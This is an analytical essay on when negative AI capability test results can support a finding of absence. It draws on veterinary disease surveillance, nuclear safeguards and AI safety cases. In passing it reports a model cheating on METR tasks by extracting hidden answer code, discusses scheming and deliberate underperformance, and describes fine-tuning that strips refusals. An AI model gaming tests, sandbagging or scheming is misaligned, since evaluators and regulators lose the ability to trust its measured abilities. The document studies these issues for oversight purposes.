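A 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers release them to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so the full period would just meet the European figure, but the scheme also permits shorter access,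 such as three days. The government keeps the threshold for which models are covered secret, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so outsiders can't tell from a model's release whether officials had a chance to test it.

Testers sometimes lose access entirely. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that Britain's AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with AISI before release, but it had reversed that request by October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's pause in its riskiest cyber tests, mostly lifted around 1 October, overlapped with this dispute. A regulator could therefore take no reassurance from AISI's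 silence in September about a new model's hacking ability.

### Which version they tested and who was already using it

Outside testers may examine a version that the public never uses. OpenAI gave GPT-5's testers early checkpoints, which are versions saved during development. METR examined an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. It dated its observations 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model. That judgment applies to the released model only if any later training added little capability.

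Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a great deal even during a 20-day evaluation. Evaluators could test early and then repeat the hardest tasks on the final version. A regulator would at least need to know which version they tested, which is one of the questions in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations.

A company's own staff may also use a model long before release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its engineers used Mythos 5.2 before release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. If the danger begins with internal use, a test shortly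 before public release is too late, and evaluators need to report their findings before staff get the model.

Evaluators who work inside a company could test models that early. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Whether this leads to earlier testing will depend on when the auditors get access to each new model.

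### What makes a true result false

A model can gain a capability while its weights stay the same, because someone may find a better way to use it. Meta found that GPT-4 Turbo was poor at hacking, but within two months Google had built tools that made the model much better at it.

Other changes can also invalidate a negative result. Evaluators who tested a single agent don't know what a hundred agents could do by dividing up the work and sharing what they learn. A newly published technique can supply the one step a model could not work out, especially if the model can search the web. Stelling and colleagues similarly point out that safeguards may need updating when attackers find new methods, even if the model's capabilities stay constant.

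Cheaper computing matters because it lets an attacker try more often. Suppose evaluators have shown that an attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of any success. If the price of an attempt falls by nine-tenths, the same money buys 10,000 attempts, and the upper limit becomes

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The model's success rate per attempt has not changed, but a regulator who accepted a 5% risk now faces a risk of up to 40%.

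When the weights do change, the old result describes a different model. A developer may update a model after release, or a customer may fine-tune it on material that the original training left out. Outsiders can fine-tune open-weight models most freely. In 2025 these trailed the best closed models by four to eight months, according to external data cited by the UK AI Security Institute. A regulator who relies on a dangerous ability being limited to a well-guarded closed model may have only that long before people can download a model with the same ability and train away its refusals.

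Beliefs about what AI in general can do become outdated as new models are released, even if no existing model changes. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

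These scores belong to different models, so they don't show that the 2025 agent improved. The finding that it fails at most freelance work may still be true, but the belief that AI agents in general do is much less secure. The other three models with results in Anthropic's comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. An official who judged the state of AI from those three would have been badly out of date the day Fable 5.2 came out.

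### How far test results lag behind the models

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of evaluators testing a series of increasingly capable AI systems. The model places danger on a single scale and estimates a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. Tests in this model can miss a capability but never give a false alarm, so the estimate is either right or too low.

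Let $y_t$ be the system's true level at time $t$, and $r(u)$ the rate at which the tests detect danger at level $u$. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level $y$ is

$$\exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the tests' sensitivity between $y$ and the true level. The larger it is, the less likely it is that every test in that range misses. If the rate is a constant $k$, the estimate soon settles at an average of $1/k$ below the truth. The probability of missing that a system has crossed a danger threshold $y^*$ is then

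$$e^{-k(y_t-y^*)}$$

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and systems that rise by one level per time step. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak set that detects danger at a quarter of the rate. Rates of 2 and 0.5 per level reproduce their results. When the tests do detect that a system has crossed the threshold, the strong set takes half a time step on average and the weak set takes one and a half. The table shows the probability that the tests never detect the crossing.

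| Where the tests are sensitive | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the scale | Almost 0% | Just under 10% |
| Mostly below level 6, threshold at 5 | About 10% | About 40% |
| Mostly below level 6, threshold set well above 6 | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Strong tests are therefore little help if they lose sensitivity before capability reaches the threshold. Even when sensitivity is spread evenly, tests are most likely to miss systems that have only just become dangerous, which are the ones a regulator most needs to catch. By the formula, the strong tests have about a 14% chance of missing a system one level past the threshold, and the weak tests have a 61% chance.

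Evaluators might respond by running only tests just beyond the threshold. Bova and colleagues show that evaluators would then miss systems approaching the threshold and could be unprepared when one reached it. If evaluators instead tested only around the current estimate, which is already too low, their errors would build up over time. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

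Competition could make old tests misleading. If competing developers pay for good tests at first and then cut the funding, the estimates stay accurate until new systems outgrow the tests. By then, officials might have seen years of accurate results and trust the tests just as the tests begin to fail.

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers don't fall on a single scale, and the detection rates of real tests are hard to estimate. But evaluators have already run out of hard enough tests. In June 2026, METR tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities (METR 2026). METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

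### Safety margins and when to test again

Since results lag and models improve, a regulator needs a safety margin, meaning a gap between the score that triggers action and the level believed to be dangerous. Suppose a developer's newest model scores a quarter of the danger level, and the ability of its models doubles every four months. Two doublings close the gap, so the developer has eight months before its models reach the danger level. If ability doubles every two months, it has only four. In general, for a score $s$, a danger level $D$ and a doubling time $T$, the time left is

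$$T \log_2\frac{D}{s}$$

This period begins on the day of the test. For Mythos 5.2, 47 days separated METR's observations from the model's release. If a regulator gets a result after the same delay, about six and a half of the eight months remain, or two and a half of the four. The length of the period also depends on the score being right. If the testers elicited only half of what the model can do, it is already at half the danger level, and the period shrinks from eight months to four, or from four to two.

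The doubling time is itself uncertain. The British institute found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and it gave that figure as an upper bound. At that rate, a regulator who tested a model at a quarter of the danger level would have 16 months before models reached that level. If the doubling time were two months instead, models would reach it in four months, and a regulator who had planned on 16 would be a year too late.

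These calculations apply to a series of new models. A single model with fixed weights can gain ability only through better tools, more computation or new techniques, and it may gain nothing for months and then a great deal at once. The calculations also need a scale on which "a quarter of the danger level" means something. Task length is such a scale, but a 25% score on a biology quiz doesn't mean that a model has a quarter of the knowledge needed to make a weapon.

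Even on a suitable scale, the margin may be impossible to measure. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR tried to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete half the time (METR, 2026). The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If the danger level were 45 hours, the model would be two doublings below it on the lower estimate and far above it on the higher one.

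METR didn't treat any of its figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research partly because OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That inference was reasonable, but inferences from a trend are least reliable for models that depart from it.

A regulator can also calculate the margin it needs from the testing schedule. Suppose evaluators test every three months and take another month to report. A developer's models then have four months to improve between one test and the report on the next. If ability doubles every four months, the regulator has to act when a model reaches half the danger level, or a quarter of it if ability doubles every two months.

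A fixed schedule won't catch sudden changes, so regulators also need certain events to trigger a retest. Sensible triggers would include further training, access to new tools, a large fall in the cost of running the model, and a published method that succeeds on a task the model had failed. Evaluators could start by repeating the hardest of the failed tasks. For this they need continued access to the same version of the model, even after the developer has replaced it. Charnock and colleagues recommend such access so that evaluators can replicate earlier results.

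### What companies and the EU require

Company safety policies provide little basis for judging how long a negative result stays valid. Stelling and colleagues think thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. But all twelve companies they studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and a company that hasn't defined its limit can't say how far a model is from it. Most of the policies also qualify important actions with phrases like "as appropriate". California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, but a violation would be hard to show if the company promised only to retest "as appropriate".

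The EU's Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to update their safety report to the AI Office if further training, new tools or more computation materially changes what a model can do. For their most capable models, they must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Charnock and colleagues say that signatories must also give outside evaluators access for monitoring after release, including to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

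At recent rates of progress, a model's ability can grow a lot in six months. If ability doubles every four months, it nearly triples between updates, so a six-month schedule gives enough warning only if a model scores below roughly 35% of the danger level. If ability doubles every two months, the limit is 12.5%, and a developer whose model scored a quarter of the danger level could have a dangerous model after four months, two months before the next scheduled update.

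## How animal-health and nuclear inspectors establish absence

A country that is free of an animal disease may restrict imports to keep it out, and its trading partners want evidence that the restrictions are justified. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) sets rules for that evidence. Veterinary authorities have to renew their negative findings, because a disease that was absent last year may have arrived since. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also has to establish absence when it checks whether countries are hiding nuclear material.

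### What it means to be free from a disease

WOAH's *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022) accepts that science can't establish absence with certainty. A country instead has to show, at a chosen level of confidence, that an infection, if present, affects less than a specified proportion of its animals. Epidemiologists call that proportion the design prevalence, and it works like the threshold rate in a capability test. WOAH defines confidence as the probability that surveillance would detect the infection if the animals had it, which is different from the probability that the country is free of it.

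Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, describe the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Early methods, such as those in Cannon and Roe's 1982 manual for veterinarians, concentrated on how many animals to test. With a perfect test and a design prevalence of 1%, officials need 299 negative animals for 95% confidence, the same as the number of failed trials that rules out a 1% success rate. Real tests miss some infected animals. If $P^*$ is the design prevalence, $Se$ the share of infected animals that the test detects, and $n$ the number tested, the detection rate is

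$$1-(1-P^* \times Se)^n$$

With a test that detects 78% of infected animals, officials need 383 animals instead of 299.

Most countries have several sources of evidence, such as slaughterhouse inspections, tests on hunted animals and reports from farmers. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced a way to combine them. Analysts draw a scenario tree for each source, starting from the assumption that the country is infected and following the steps to a positive or negative result. The branches allow for groups of animals at higher risk and for tests of different quality. Analysts then multiply the probabilities that each source misses the infection. If one source detects it 70% of the time and an independent one 50%, both miss it 15% of the time, so together they detect it 85% of the time.

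Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, applied scenario trees to the fox tapeworm, a parasite of foxes and rodents that can kill people. They found that a large sample can provide little evidence of absence. Swedish inspectors checked 47,310 wild boar in 2009, but had only about a 3% chance of detecting the parasite if it was present. Infected boar would have been rare, and the inspectors, usually laypeople, would probably have missed the signs. Tests on 305 foxes that year provided much better evidence. Wahlström and colleagues estimated that better-trained inspectors and a DNA test on every suspicious sample could raise the chance of detection in boar to about 85%.

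WOAH also lets a country claim freedom from a disease without a dedicated survey if nobody has found it there for at least 25 years. The disease must also produce recognisable signs, and for the last ten years the country must have controlled imports, made the disease notifiable, run an early warning system and not vaccinated against it. The early warning system must legally require vets to report suspected cases. These rules apply Goldberg's idea, since they make it likely that officials would have heard about the disease if it were present.

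### How confidence changes between surveys

Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that the tapeworm has reached their country and infects at least 1% of foxes. They test 300 foxes with the test that detects 78% of infected animals. If 1% of foxes are infected, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If every fox tests negative, the probability that the tapeworm is present at that level falls to about 4%, as it did for an AI capability after a test with the same detection rate.

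The parasite may arrive before the next survey, however. Let $q$ be the probability of infection after the last survey and $i$ the chance of introduction since then. The probability before the next survey is

$$p_{\text{next}} = q + i - qi$$

The last term avoids double-counting cases in which the parasite was already present and arrived again. With a 5% chance of introduction, the probability that the parasite is present rises from 4% to about 9%. A second clean survey of the same quality lowers it to about 1%. If officials keep surveying once per period and every survey is clean, the probability settles at about 0.6% after each survey and 5.6% before the next. If they stop after the second survey, the probability climbs to about 23% over the next five periods.

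Repeated surveys also make the starting belief matter less. Wahlström and colleagues assumed a 50% chance that each country was infected in 2000, and found that starting from 20% instead made no difference to their results for the end of 2009. Two regulators who disagree about an AI model could similarly converge, but only if each round of tests could find a capability that earlier rounds missed.

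The chance of introduction is often the least certain number in the calculation. Meletis and colleagues think it is almost impossible to estimate from data, because there are too few comparable cases. Wahlström and colleagues based their estimate largely on assumptions about dogs. Their most likely values for Sweden were a 45% chance each year that an infected dog would enter the country, a 60% chance that it would shed enough eggs, and a 50% chance that the eggs would start a lasting infection. The product is about 13.5% a year, and the researchers suspected their estimate was too high. The equivalent for AI is the chance that a new tool or technique gives an existing model the capability, and evaluators have even less evidence for estimating that.

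### The tapeworm in Sweden

Wahlström and colleagues estimated a 99% probability that Sweden was free of the tapeworm at the end of 2009. They published the estimate in February 2011. Scientists first detected the parasite in Sweden that same month, in a fox shot on the west coast in 2010, according to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*. *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* reports that a follow-up survey of 2,985 foxes found three infected, a prevalence of about 0.1%.

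This did not refute the 99% estimate, which was about whether the tapeworm infected at least 1% of foxes. Wahlström and colleagues had also calculated the probability of freedom with lower design prevalences for foxes:

| Design prevalence in foxes | Sweden | Norway | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 54% | 35% | 98% |

The same evidence indicated that Sweden was almost certainly free of the parasite at one prevalence threshold but left the question nearly open at another. A survey of 300 foxes would have had only about a 21% chance of detecting the parasite at the 0.1% prevalence that scientists later found. Finland's figure stayed the same because it also had strong evidence from raccoon dogs and voles, for which the assumed prevalences did not change.

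Under WOAH's rules, finding an infection at any prevalence normally ends a country's claim to be free of it. A country can therefore use a 1% design prevalence to gain infection-free status and still lose that status over one infected animal. An AI regulator could likewise accept evidence that a model's success rate is below 1% as grounds for a finding of absence, and withdraw that finding after one confirmed success.

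European law also requires findings of absence to be renewed. To keep special rules for incoming dogs, Finland, Ireland, Northern Ireland and Norway have to survey wild animals every year for the tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis*. Each survey must have 95% confidence of detecting the parasite at a prevalence of 1%. *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026* (Rusinà and Zancanaro, 2026) concluded that all four had met the requirements and that none had found the parasite. Malta has no wild red foxes, so it has to watch for foxes instead of testing for the tapeworm.

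### Nuclear inspectors and undeclared material

The IAEA checks that countries don't divert material from civil nuclear programmes to weapons. To plan inspections, it first needs to know how much missing material would matter, so it defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives this as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

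The Agency's detection probability is the chance that inspectors would discover a diversion of a given size if it had happened. If a store holds 100 cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium, an operator who wants 8 kg could empty eight of them. Inspectors who open 25 cans at random would then have about a 91% chance of finding at least one empty can. The operator could instead take 80 grams from every can. Inspectors who looked only for empty cans would then find nothing, even if they opened all 100, so they also need to weigh or measure the contents precisely enough to notice the smaller loss.

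Nuclear inspectors have to discover a diversion of material soon enough for other countries to respond. According to the IAEA glossary quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time to detection should roughly match the time a country would need to turn the material into weapon components. The calculation assumes that the country has already built the secret facilities, tested its processes and made the non-nuclear parts. The traditional goal is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. An AI regulator could base its testing schedule on the similarly pessimistic assumption that an attacker has everything ready except the model.

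Until 1991, nuclear inspectors concentrated on material that countries had declared. Iraq declared its research reactors and their fuel, and routine inspections found nothing alarming. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where inspectors had been checking the declared reactors. The earlier inspections had provided evidence about the declared fuel but almost none about the rest of the country. Similarly, evaluators who test only the model a developer offers them learn little about a stronger model that the developer uses internally.

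The IAEA's member states responded with the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For a country that accepts it, the Agency can eventually draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. To do so, the Agency must find no sign that the country diverted declared material and, in the wording of an IAEA (2025) report on Iran, "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities". It looks for such indications by comparing the country's declarations with inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images and other information.

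A country doesn't receive the broader conclusion just by granting access. Of the 137 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in 2024, the IAEA drew it for 75. For 61 others, it concluded only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, told the IAEA's board in 2026 that 63 countries were still under evaluation. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* covers 31 countries without a protocol, for which the conclusion was also limited to declared material. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about countries whose old agreements suspend its right to verify what they have.

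AI evaluators could grade their conclusions in the same way. A team that tested one version of a model through an outside interface could report only on that version and interface. To draw conclusions about all the company's models, a team would need to be able to look for other versions and check the developer's account of them.

### "No evidence" that BSE could infect people

British officials made a serious mistake about the absence of risk to humans from bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". Government vets discovered this fatal brain disease of cattle in December 1986. According to the official BSE Inquiry, the government told the public for ten years that there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans, that it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that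 BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease in people.

Much of the reassurance about BSE came from scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, considers the lack of evidence that scrapie infects people a strong reason to think that it doesn't. In 1987 Brown and colleagues published the results of a 15-year investigation in France and a review of the world literature. This work met Walton's two conditions, that the body of information is complete enough and that it has been searched thoroughly. Scientists then based most of their risk assessments of BSE on an analogy with scrapie. But the long record of human exposure to scrapie was evidence about BSE only if the two diseases behaved alike in humans, which nobody had established.

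For BSE, the condition most clearly missing was time. Diseases of this kind can take many years to cause symptoms, so in the late 1980s doctors would have seen no human cases whether or not BSE could infect people. Britain set up national surveillance of CJD in 1990, and its scientists eventually identified and reported the new form. This was a competent source looking for the right thing, but the lack of reported cases in its early years was very weak evidence that BSE could not infect people. If the surveillance had a 5% chance of finding a case by a certain date, assuming BSE could infect people, then no report by that date should have lowered the probability that it could from 30% to only 29%.

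"No evidence" accurately described what doctors had seen, but it left out that it was too early to expect them to see anything. The public could probably have understood that qualification. Cummings gave 879 people short public-health scenarios, including some about scrapie and BSE, and found that they adjusted their judgements according to how complete the evidence was and how thoroughly investigators had searched it.

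A regulator could make the same mistake with a model released last month. If a biological attack takes a year to prepare, the lack of reported attacks provides almost no evidence yet about whether the model can help with one. An earlier model's clean record can substitute for that evidence only if the new model resembles the earlier one in relevant ways.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

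Veterinary laboratories can measure how often their tests work. Norway's laboratory adds tapeworm eggs, or a whole worm, to samples and checks whether its test detects them. From 2015 to 2025, the test detected them in 228 of 262 samples (87%), but in only 76% of those with five eggs, according to Rusinà and Zancanaro. Finland's laboratory tests a spiked sample alongside its routine ones and repeats the whole batch if the spiked sample comes out negative. Officials can put such measurements directly into the formula for the detection rate. AI developers almost never publish equivalent measurements, as Kaur complained.

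The target is also easier to define than an AI capability. The tapeworm has distinctive DNA, and a kilogram of plutonium is the same substance in any country. Defining an infected herd can still be difficult. Bovine viral diarrhoea, a cattle virus, infects some animals for life and others for only a few weeks, and vets can't currently detect it in unborn calves. Meletis and colleagues note that a surveillance programme must decide which of these animals count. Once it has decided, whether a cow is infected doesn't depend on how the vet examines it, whereas a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack depends on its prompt, tools and computing budget, as GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores showed.

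Sampling is also harder for AI evaluators than for animal-health inspectors. Finland estimates that it has 366,270 foxes and raccoon dogs, and it can spread its tests across the country and the year. AI evaluators have no such estimate of the ways to use a model, so they can't draw a representative sample.

Nuclear safeguards are a closer model than fox tapeworm surveys for dealing with AI developers that withhold information or models that underperform on purpose, because countries sometimes hide nuclear programmes. But enriching uranium takes large facilities that leave physical traces, while someone can discover a better way to prompt a model without leaving any. AI regulators also have no agreed threshold equivalent to the 8 kg of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards. Developers mostly decide for themselves how much help with a weapon is too much, so two companies that both report a capability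 as absent may be using different thresholds.

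## Test designs that could support a finding of absence

AI evaluators could check how often their tests work by running them on models whose abilities someone else already knows. Norway's veterinary laboratory checks its tapeworm test in a similar way, by planting eggs in some of the samples. Evaluators could also look for tasks that any attacker would have to complete, put in as much effort as a real attacker would, or run trials to see how much better people do with the model's help. Each design supports a different claim about what a model can't do.

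### Failing a task that the harm requires

An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear operators and airlines have long used safety cases.

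A developer following the template begins by describing ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technically competent person with no security training uses the model to attack critical infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest ways to do harm, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. It then picks proxy tasks, such as hacking puzzles, and measures how well people of different skill levels do on them without AI. The model passes as safe if it can't raise the untrained person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Finally, the developer has to show that it drew out the model's abilities. If the attackers could be sophisticated, it should ideally keep trying until no known technique would predictably improve the model's performance by a large amount.

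If causing the harm requires a task the model can't do, the model can't cause the harm, however hard the task is. Choosing an easy task adds a safety margin.

The template, however, only requires proxy tasks to be strong predictors of the dangerous ability, not strictly necessary for it. Suppose 80% of models that can carry out the attack can also do the proxy task, and the test has a 90% chance of detecting that they can do the proxy task. The test would then detect 72% of the models capable of the attack. A regulator who started with a 30% probability that the model has the capability would still put it at about 11% after a null result.

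*Humanity's First Exam* showed that a task that is easy for people may be hard for a model, so a model that fails it may still pass one that people find harder. A margin protects against poor elicitation only if it is larger than the improvement that better elicitation could bring. Few margins would have exceeded the gain in hacking that GPT-4 Turbo got from Google's tools.

Goemans and colleagues list several other ways the argument could fail. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may not know to test for them. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly on. A hostile state may have better training data than the testers. The template also omits tests for entirely new kinds of attack and relies on monitoring after release to detect them. Monitoring gives little protection with an open-weight model, because the developer can't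 withdraw it.

Even a well-built case can leave a lot of doubt, because small doubts about each component add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of the cyber template. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a regulator would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component. With 95% confidence in each, its overall confidence would be only about 70%. These figures assume that the components are independent. A case with several separate arguments for the same claim might leave less doubt.

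Google DeepMind later published an inability argument about scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the developer doesn't want). DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation. Its tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities. Six outside reviewers then looked for flaws, each working about one day a week for three months, and published the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026).

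The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, bad code ran for 45 minutes at the trading firm Knight Capital and cost it more than $460 million. These incidents show that one change accepted under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, and a model might need only modest stealth to get one accepted. But both were accidents, so they don't show that someone could have slipped the same change past colleagues on purpose.

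The reviewers considered DeepMind's results moderate evidence that the model did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They also found the stealth tests less independent of one another than one would expect from their number. They were judging a finished argument about a particular model rather than a template, and the inference from task performance to harm was still one of its weakest steps.

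METR used an inability argument with an explicit margin when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR's pessimistic projection for OpenAI's models over the following six months was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. It considered even that level too low for a model to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to survive on its own while evading shutdown.

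Because METR made the projection in advance, the claim covered models that did not yet exist. But it depended on the trend continuing and on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, such as that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR had also shown only that its tasks could measure abilities up to about ten hours, so it had to judge what a 20-hour model could do partly from experience with weaker models.

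An inability argument needs tasks the model still fails, and these are running out for leading models, as METR found with Claude Mythos 5. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every few months. A developer can hardly argue that its best model lacks apprentice-level hacking skills when comparable models have broken into a real company. The argument can still work for weaker models, or for harder thresholds such as designing a novel weapon.

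### Putting in as much effort as an attacker

Testers can also make the narrower claim that a particular kind of attacker couldn't get a dangerous ability out of a model, rather than that nobody could. To support this, they describe the attacker's skill, tools, money and data, give themselves at least as much of each, and try to make the model as dangerous as they can. If they can't get the ability out of the model, that attacker probably couldn't either.

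Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable the model could become in biology and hacking by training it further with some of the company's best methods. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

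The extra training nearly eliminated refusals and raised many biology scores substantially. The model still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The training helped little with hacking. Without hints, the model scored zero on five simulated networks, which were simpler than real ones.

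Repeated attempts could still have made the model useful to some attackers. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed in a live system.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for changes that it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so the review did not cover flaws that would take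 longer to fix.

The null result therefore supports the claim that an attacker with these resources, using the methods of mid-2025, could not have taken gpt-oss-120b past OpenAI's threshold. It is much weaker evidence about what a government with more money and better data could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

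Part of their reassurance came from comparing the model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the threshold. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* questions that judgement. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI reported, and OpenAI didn't explain why this fell short of dangerous. If o3 was already dangerous, showing that a model is somewhat weaker than o3 doesn't show that it is safe.

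In its comparison with other open-weight models, OpenAI didn't give those models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This made gpt-oss look more advanced relative to them than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that releasing it added little danger. But Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of releases could add a lot of danger even if each adds little.

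Few developers have published anything similar. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such tests before release. They add that no standard procedure exists and that most research has looked at further training, although attackers can modify a model in many other ways. An attacker can also supply missing knowledge without modifying the model. In one experiment they describe, a model whose developers had kept dangerous biology out of its training could still answer questions on the subject when given a text containing the answers.

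*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats worst-case testing as a necessary step before an open-weight release. The case for it is strong because attackers can keep the model for years, while the testers' advantage shrinks as better methods become public. For a closed model, evaluators limited to the public interface can reproduce what a customer could do to misuse it, but not what a thief could do with stolen weights.

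### Measuring the evaluator

The calculations so far assume a detection rate, but a regulator could have it measured. An organiser would prepare a set of models, some that have a particular ability and some that lack it, and give them to an evaluator without saying which are which. The organiser would then count how many of the capable models the evaluator identifies and how many of the others it wrongly flags. The second count is needed because an evaluator that flagged every model would find every capable one.

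The number of models tested limits how precisely an evaluator can measure the detection rate. Suppose an evaluator finds the ability in 18 of 20 models that have it and raises no false alarms. The estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. If a regulator starts with a 30% probability that a new model has the ability, a null result would lower that probability to about 4% using the 90% estimate. Across the confidence interval, it would range from about 0.5% to 12%.

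If the evaluator finds the ability in all $n$ capable models, the regulator can be 95% confident that the detection rate is at least

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

If evaluators detect the capability in all 20 test models known to have it, they can conclude with 95% confidence that their detection rate is at least 86%. Showing a rate of at least 90% takes 29 models without a miss. To lower the regulator's probability that a model has the capability from 30% to below 1%, the rate would have to be nearly 98%, which would take about 126 models to show. Few organisers could prepare so many convincingly different models, so a measured detection rate will probably remain imprecise.

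To make a capable model, organisers can train a model to conceal an ability it already has, or teach a new ability to a model that lacks it. The ability needn't be dangerous; knowledge of an obscure but harmless laboratory technique could stand in for knowledge of a weapon. Organisers can also use models whose abilities testers once missed. In the spring of 2024, for example, GPT-4 Turbo would have been a good check on whether Meta's hacking test was enough.

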